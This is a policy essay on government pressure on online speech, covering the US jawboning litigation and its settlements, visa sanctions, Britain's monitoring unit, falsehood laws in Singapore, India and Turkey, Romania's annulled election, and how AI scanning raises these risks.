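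Jill Hines, a health activist from Louisiana, came closest to linking Facebook's restrictions on her posts to government pressure. But Facebook had begun restricting her posts before nearly all of its contacts with the White House and the CDC, and those contacts had largely died down by the time she sued in August 2022. Facebook could also keep enforcing its rules even if a court ordered the government to stop contacting it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett noted that tracing past injuries to officials would have been decisive if the plaintiffs had asked for compensation instead of an injunction.

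The reasoning follows *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, a 2013 decision that rejected a lawsuit by people who feared secret government surveillance. Law professor Genevieve Lakier pointed out in Stanford Law School's *The Supreme Court's Jawboning Decision* that Alito had written that decision and did not acknowledge the inconsistency. The stricter rule creates a serious problem in jawboning cases because a user whose post vanishes rarely knows whether an official asked for its removal, and more discreet pressure is harder to prove.

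The case ended in a settlement. Judge Terry Doughty, whose original injunction the Supreme Court had overturned, signed it in March 2026, according to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. For ten years, the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA may not threaten five social media platforms with punishment to make them suppress lawful posts. They may still tell a platform that a post is false and give it information to use as it likes. The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana protects only the plaintiffs' own posts and does not bind the White House or the FBI.

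The decree is weak evidence about what happened in 2021 because it contains no admission and the government that signed it already agreed with the plaintiffs. Two of the original plaintiffs had left the case to take posts in the health department, one as director of the National Institutes of Health. In May 2026 the Justice Department (2026) also settled a suit by Alex Berenson, a writer whom Twitter had banned in 2021.

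The Trump administration has condemned jawboning but has also practised it. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi said her department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and Apple removed it. The decree would not have prevented this, because it covers neither app stores nor the Justice Department.

### A board and a grant-maker

The Department of Homeland Security announced its Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022. The department said the board would set standards for existing work on threats such as Russian disinformation and false promises by human smugglers, and would have no power over anyone's speech. But the department had not published the board's charter, and the name suggested an office that ruled on truth. Critics circulated partisan posts by its director, Nina Jankowicz, who received threats. The department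 suspended the board after three weeks and abolished it in August, after its outside advisers found no need for it.

No evidence has emerged that the board restricted anyone's speech. But internal documents released by two Republican senators included plans for officials to meet Twitter executives about working together, so critics had reason to ask what the board would do. A published charter limiting the board to foreign influence operations would have answered them better than assurances given after the announcement.

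In 2023, Texas and two conservative outlets, the Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued the State Department, alleging that its Global Engagement Center had funded and promoted tools that steer advertisers and platforms away from disfavoured news sites. The Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that rated news sites for advertisers, received an award of about $100,000 with the center's support. In December 2022 it listed both outlets among the ten American sites with the highest risk of disinformation.

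In the center's defence, the award had not paid for that list. The Congressional Research Service noted that some of the disputed actions were allegedly unrelated to the grants. But a small grant can lend an organisation the government's credibility, and an American publisher that loses advertising cannot appeal a foreign organisation's rating.

The trial judge refused to dismiss the suit and allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence. The Justice Department announced a settlement in April 2026, before any court had tested the claims. Bloomberg Law's *Daily Wire, Trump State Department Resolve Censorship Claims* (2026) reports that the State Department agreed not to use technology to knowingly suppress or demonetize Americans' protected speech. The Iran Disinformation Project's attacks on Americans remain the clearest documented harm.

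### American penalties for foreign "censors"

In May 2025 Rubio extended the accusation of censorship to foreigners. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces new visa restriction policy for foreign nationals who censor Americans* records that he planned to refuse visas to people who threatened Americans with arrest over posts made on US soil, or who demanded that American platforms adopt global moderation rules. In July the Treasury froze any American assets of Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge who had ordered platforms to block accounts and had suspended X in Brazil. It lifted the sanctions in December.

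Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and the others worked for organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The department used a law that lets it exclude foreigners whose presence could have serious foreign policy consequences, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *State Department imposes visa sanctions for alleged censorship*. Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025) reported that the French and German governments called the bans unacceptable intimidation.

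Rubio's policy has a reasonable argument behind it. If a platform changes its worldwide rules to satisfy a foreign regulator, Americans lose speech under a law they had no vote on. The best example is Breton's August 2024 letter to Elon Musk, sent shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. Breton reminded Musk of X's duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on platforms, and mentioned possible penalties. A similar letter from an American regulator would raise the same questions as *Vullo*. The European Commission publicly distanced itself from Breton's letter, and the interview went ahead.

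David Kaye, a law professor and the UN's former expert on free expression, rejected the charge against Europe in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* (2026), writing that there was no censorship and no discrimination against viewpoints. The EU's €120 million fine on X in late 2025, which Rubio's supporters cite, was for misleading verification badges and for failing to give information to the public and researchers, not for carrying any opinion. Still, a law that requires platforms to reduce "systemic risks" gives regulators considerable discretion, and Breton showed how an official could exploit it.

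The policy's treatment of people with no public power is harder to defend. A coalition of technology researchers sued in March 2026. The government maintained that the five had acted for foreign governments, which the coalition's lawyers disputed (Poynter, 2026). In July Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably discriminates by viewpoint because it targets only people who favour more moderation. He accepted that the government may have a legitimate interest in excluding foreign officials who censor Americans, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*, by members of the organisation that brought the suit. In November he clarified that the suspension also covers a disputed paragraph, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's docket for *Coalition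 for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

Some foreign researchers in the United States had already stopped or narrowed their work, or avoided speaking publicly. A policy against censorship had therefore left fewer people studying influence operations.

### Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit

Britain's government set up its Counter Disinformation Unit in 2019, and the unit spent much of the pandemic tracking claims about COVID-19. In January 2023 the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch published *Ministry of Truth*, based largely on data-protection and freedom-of-information requests. The group reported that this unit and others in government had recorded comments by critics of pandemic policy, including the Conservative MP David Davis and the journalist Peter Hitchens. The Telegraph later reported similar records on Carl Heneghan, an Oxford professor who questioned lockdowns,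 and Molly Kingsley, who campaigned against closing schools.

The government replied that the unit tracked narratives rather than individuals, used only public material, and left platforms to make their own decisions about the posts it referred. It also said officials were forbidden to refer posts by journalists or politicians. The published records do not appear to show that any of the four had a post removed because of the unit. This makes the British case milder than the White House's dealings with Facebook.

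However, the distinction between narratives and individuals matters little to someone named in a government file on disinformation. Davis and Heneghan were criticising policy, which is not a foreign threat, and the ban on referrals did not protect campaigners like Kingsley. No statute defined whom the unit could watch, and people learned they were in its files only by asking for their data. The unit's aim was legitimate, but the public could not check whether its methods were necessary. The government renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team in 2023.

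### Laws that let ministers decide what is true

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 lets any minister order a correction to a statement he considers false if he thinks the order is in the public interest. The usual order leaves the post up but makes its author add a notice linking to the government's account. The minister can also order the statement taken down. Someone who disobeys faces up to a year in prison and a fine of S$20,000.

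Singapore's government argues that readers can see both the original statement and the correction, and that ministers must act fast because a rumour can spread before a court can hear the case. It used the law against many false claims about COVID-19, but the first orders, in late 2019, went to an opposition politician, a dissident website and an opposition party. An author who receives an order must comply, then ask the same minister to reconsider, before going to court. The court can consider whether the statement was false, but not whether the correction was proportionate. Singapore's highest court upheld the law in 2021.

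India tried a similar idea through platforms. A 2023 rule required them to make reasonable efforts not to carry anything about the central government's business that its fact-check unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading". A platform that ignored the unit risked losing its protection from lawsuits over users' posts. Few companies would take that risk to defend a user's joke, so Kunal Kamra, a comedian who mocks politicians, challenged the rule, as did associations of journalists and publishers.

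In January 2024 two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed, so the case went to a third. The government formally named its fact-check unit on 20 March, and the Supreme Court suspended it a day later. In September the third judge, A. S. Chandurkar, found the rule unconstitutional. He held that its key words were vague, that the state has no power to sort speech into true and false in this way, and that the rule lacked adequate safeguards. He also saw no reason to restrict false claims about the government online but not in print. The rule was only weakly linked to a real threat, because it covered errors about the government's business whether or not they endangered anybody.

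Less independent courts give no such protection. *Chilling Legislation* (2023), Gabrielle Lim and Samantha Bradshaw's survey for the Center for International Media Assistance, found that 78 countries passed or amended laws against false information between 2011 and 2022. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted 34 journalists in prison on false-news charges in its 2020 census, which covers only those in prison on one day and misses journalists who were fined, briefly detained or frightened into silence. Lim and Bradshaw's figure has the opposite problem, because it includes laws that governments seldom use.

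Turkey shows how such a law works in practice. Since October 2022, anyone who publicly spreads false information that could disturb public peace has faced up to three years in prison. In December 2022, police arrested Sinan Aygül, a local journalist who had tweeted an allegation that men including police officers and soldiers had abused a teenage girl. He had already withdrawn the story and apologised for not checking it, but a court sentenced him to ten months in prison for a mistake that a newspaper would normally handle by printing a correction.

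### Romania's annulled election

Romania cancelled the votes of about 9.4 million people without directly restricting anyone's speech. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with single-digit support in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election with 23%. The Constitutional Court approved the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified intelligence documents about the campaign. The court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off, when Romanians abroad were already voting.

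The documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, including nearly 800 that had been mostly inactive for years. One TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. The documents compared the methods to Russian operations elsewhere but did not establish that Moscow had run this one. Snoop, a Romanian investigative site, then reported that tax inspectors had traced payments for one of the TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a governing party with its own candidate.

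The court cited undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI, which in its view had manipulated voters and given candidates unequal chances. The funding was the better ground, because a false declaration can be proved without knowing what influenced voters. Nobody had shown how many votes the videos changed, and Georgescu also drew on real anger about prices and corruption. The Russian trolls of 2016 had little measurable effect on votes, so a large TikTok operation doesn't prove that an election was stolen. But TikTok in 2024 gave unknown accounts a better chance of reaching strangers than Twitter did in 2016, so the comparison can't rule out an effect.

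In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, wrote that courts should annul elections only in very exceptional circumstances, explain the evidence precisely, and not rely on classified intelligence alone. In September, prosecutors charged Georgescu with plotting against the constitutional order and described a Russian campaign in more detail. Even if they prove it, the public received the evidence that could have justified the annulment nine months too late.

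Protecting an election is a legitimate aim, and the court had some legal basis, but it is doubtful that annulling the vote was necessary or proportionate. Officials could have investigated the money and told voters about it before the first round. The rerun did not quiet the dispute. Election authorities barred Georgescu, another far-right candidate won the new first round with 41%, and the centrist Nicușor Dan then won the presidency.

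### How AI sharpens the risks

Monitoring used to be limited by the number of people who could read posts. AI can scan everyone's, so a government no longer needs a reason to pick out a particular person first. Britain paid Logically, a company that uses AI to scan social media, more than £1.2 million for work that included pandemic misinformation. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' accounts and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. A federal court later ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment by trying to arrest and deport students and academics over pro-Palestinian advocacy.

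Screening more accounts produces more errors. When fake accounts are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more real people than fakes. A platform that acts on a wrong flag may lock the person's account, but immigration officials or prosecutors who trust the same score may deport or charge them.

Fear of AI personas also strengthens the case for making everyone prove who they are online. From 2007, South Korea required users of large websites to verify their identity. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of one company's sites. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in 2012, finding no clear fall in illegal posts and serious harm to anonymous speech. *Personhood credentials* (Steven Adler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a less intrusive check, a cryptographic token that shows a website that its holder is a real person without showing which one.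 A government that controlled the issuer could still refuse tokens to its critics.

AI makes it easier to dismiss real opposition as synthetic or foreign. An early warning came in October 2020, when platforms suppressed a news report about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter because they thought the material came from a Russian hack. The FBI had warned them of a possible operation like this. The laptop was real, and prosecutors used it as evidence against Hunter Biden in 2024. An official who dislikes a protest can now point to real examples of AI accounts that support it, such as the Chinese-linked ones that joined the argument over American data centers.

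### Recurring features and safeguards

In the worst cases, officials act out of public view or decide what is true, and the people affected live in the country, are expressing their own views, and can't get a timely hearing.

| Case | Whose speech or vote | Hidden at the time? | Who could overrule officials? | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House and Facebook | American users | Mostly | Courts, but the plaintiffs lacked standing | Disclosure of emails in the lawsuit |
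| British monitoring unit | British critics of policy | Yes | No dedicated body | Data requests; ban on referring journalists' and politicians' posts |
| American visa policy | Foreign researchers and campaigners | Partly | Federal courts | Suspension by a judge |
| Singapore's falsehoods law | Anyone posting in public | No | Courts, after compliance and on narrow grounds | The original post usually stays up |
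| India's fact-check unit | Anyone posting about the central government | No | Courts | Suspension a day after the unit was named |
| Romania's annulment | All voters | The evidence was, until two days before | Nobody in Romania | A new election |

Openness alone is a weak safeguard. Singapore's orders against online posts are public, but the minister who issues an order is often the person the post criticised. France's VIGINUM has caused far less trouble, largely because it does not target domestic speakers or judge whether claims are true.

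Rules about how agencies contact platforms also help. CISA's notice that a platform could ignore its reports was easy to include and is the best evidence that the agency was not threatening anyone. A public log of every government request to a platform, with entries delayed during investigations, would let users find out why a post had been removed. It would also supply the link between an official's request and a post's removal that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not prove.

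Courts limited the harm most when they acted early. India's Supreme Court stopped the fact-check unit before it could have much effect. The American plaintiffs sued in May 2022 but didn't get their decree until almost four years later, after the pandemic had ended and the officials who wrote the emails had left the government.
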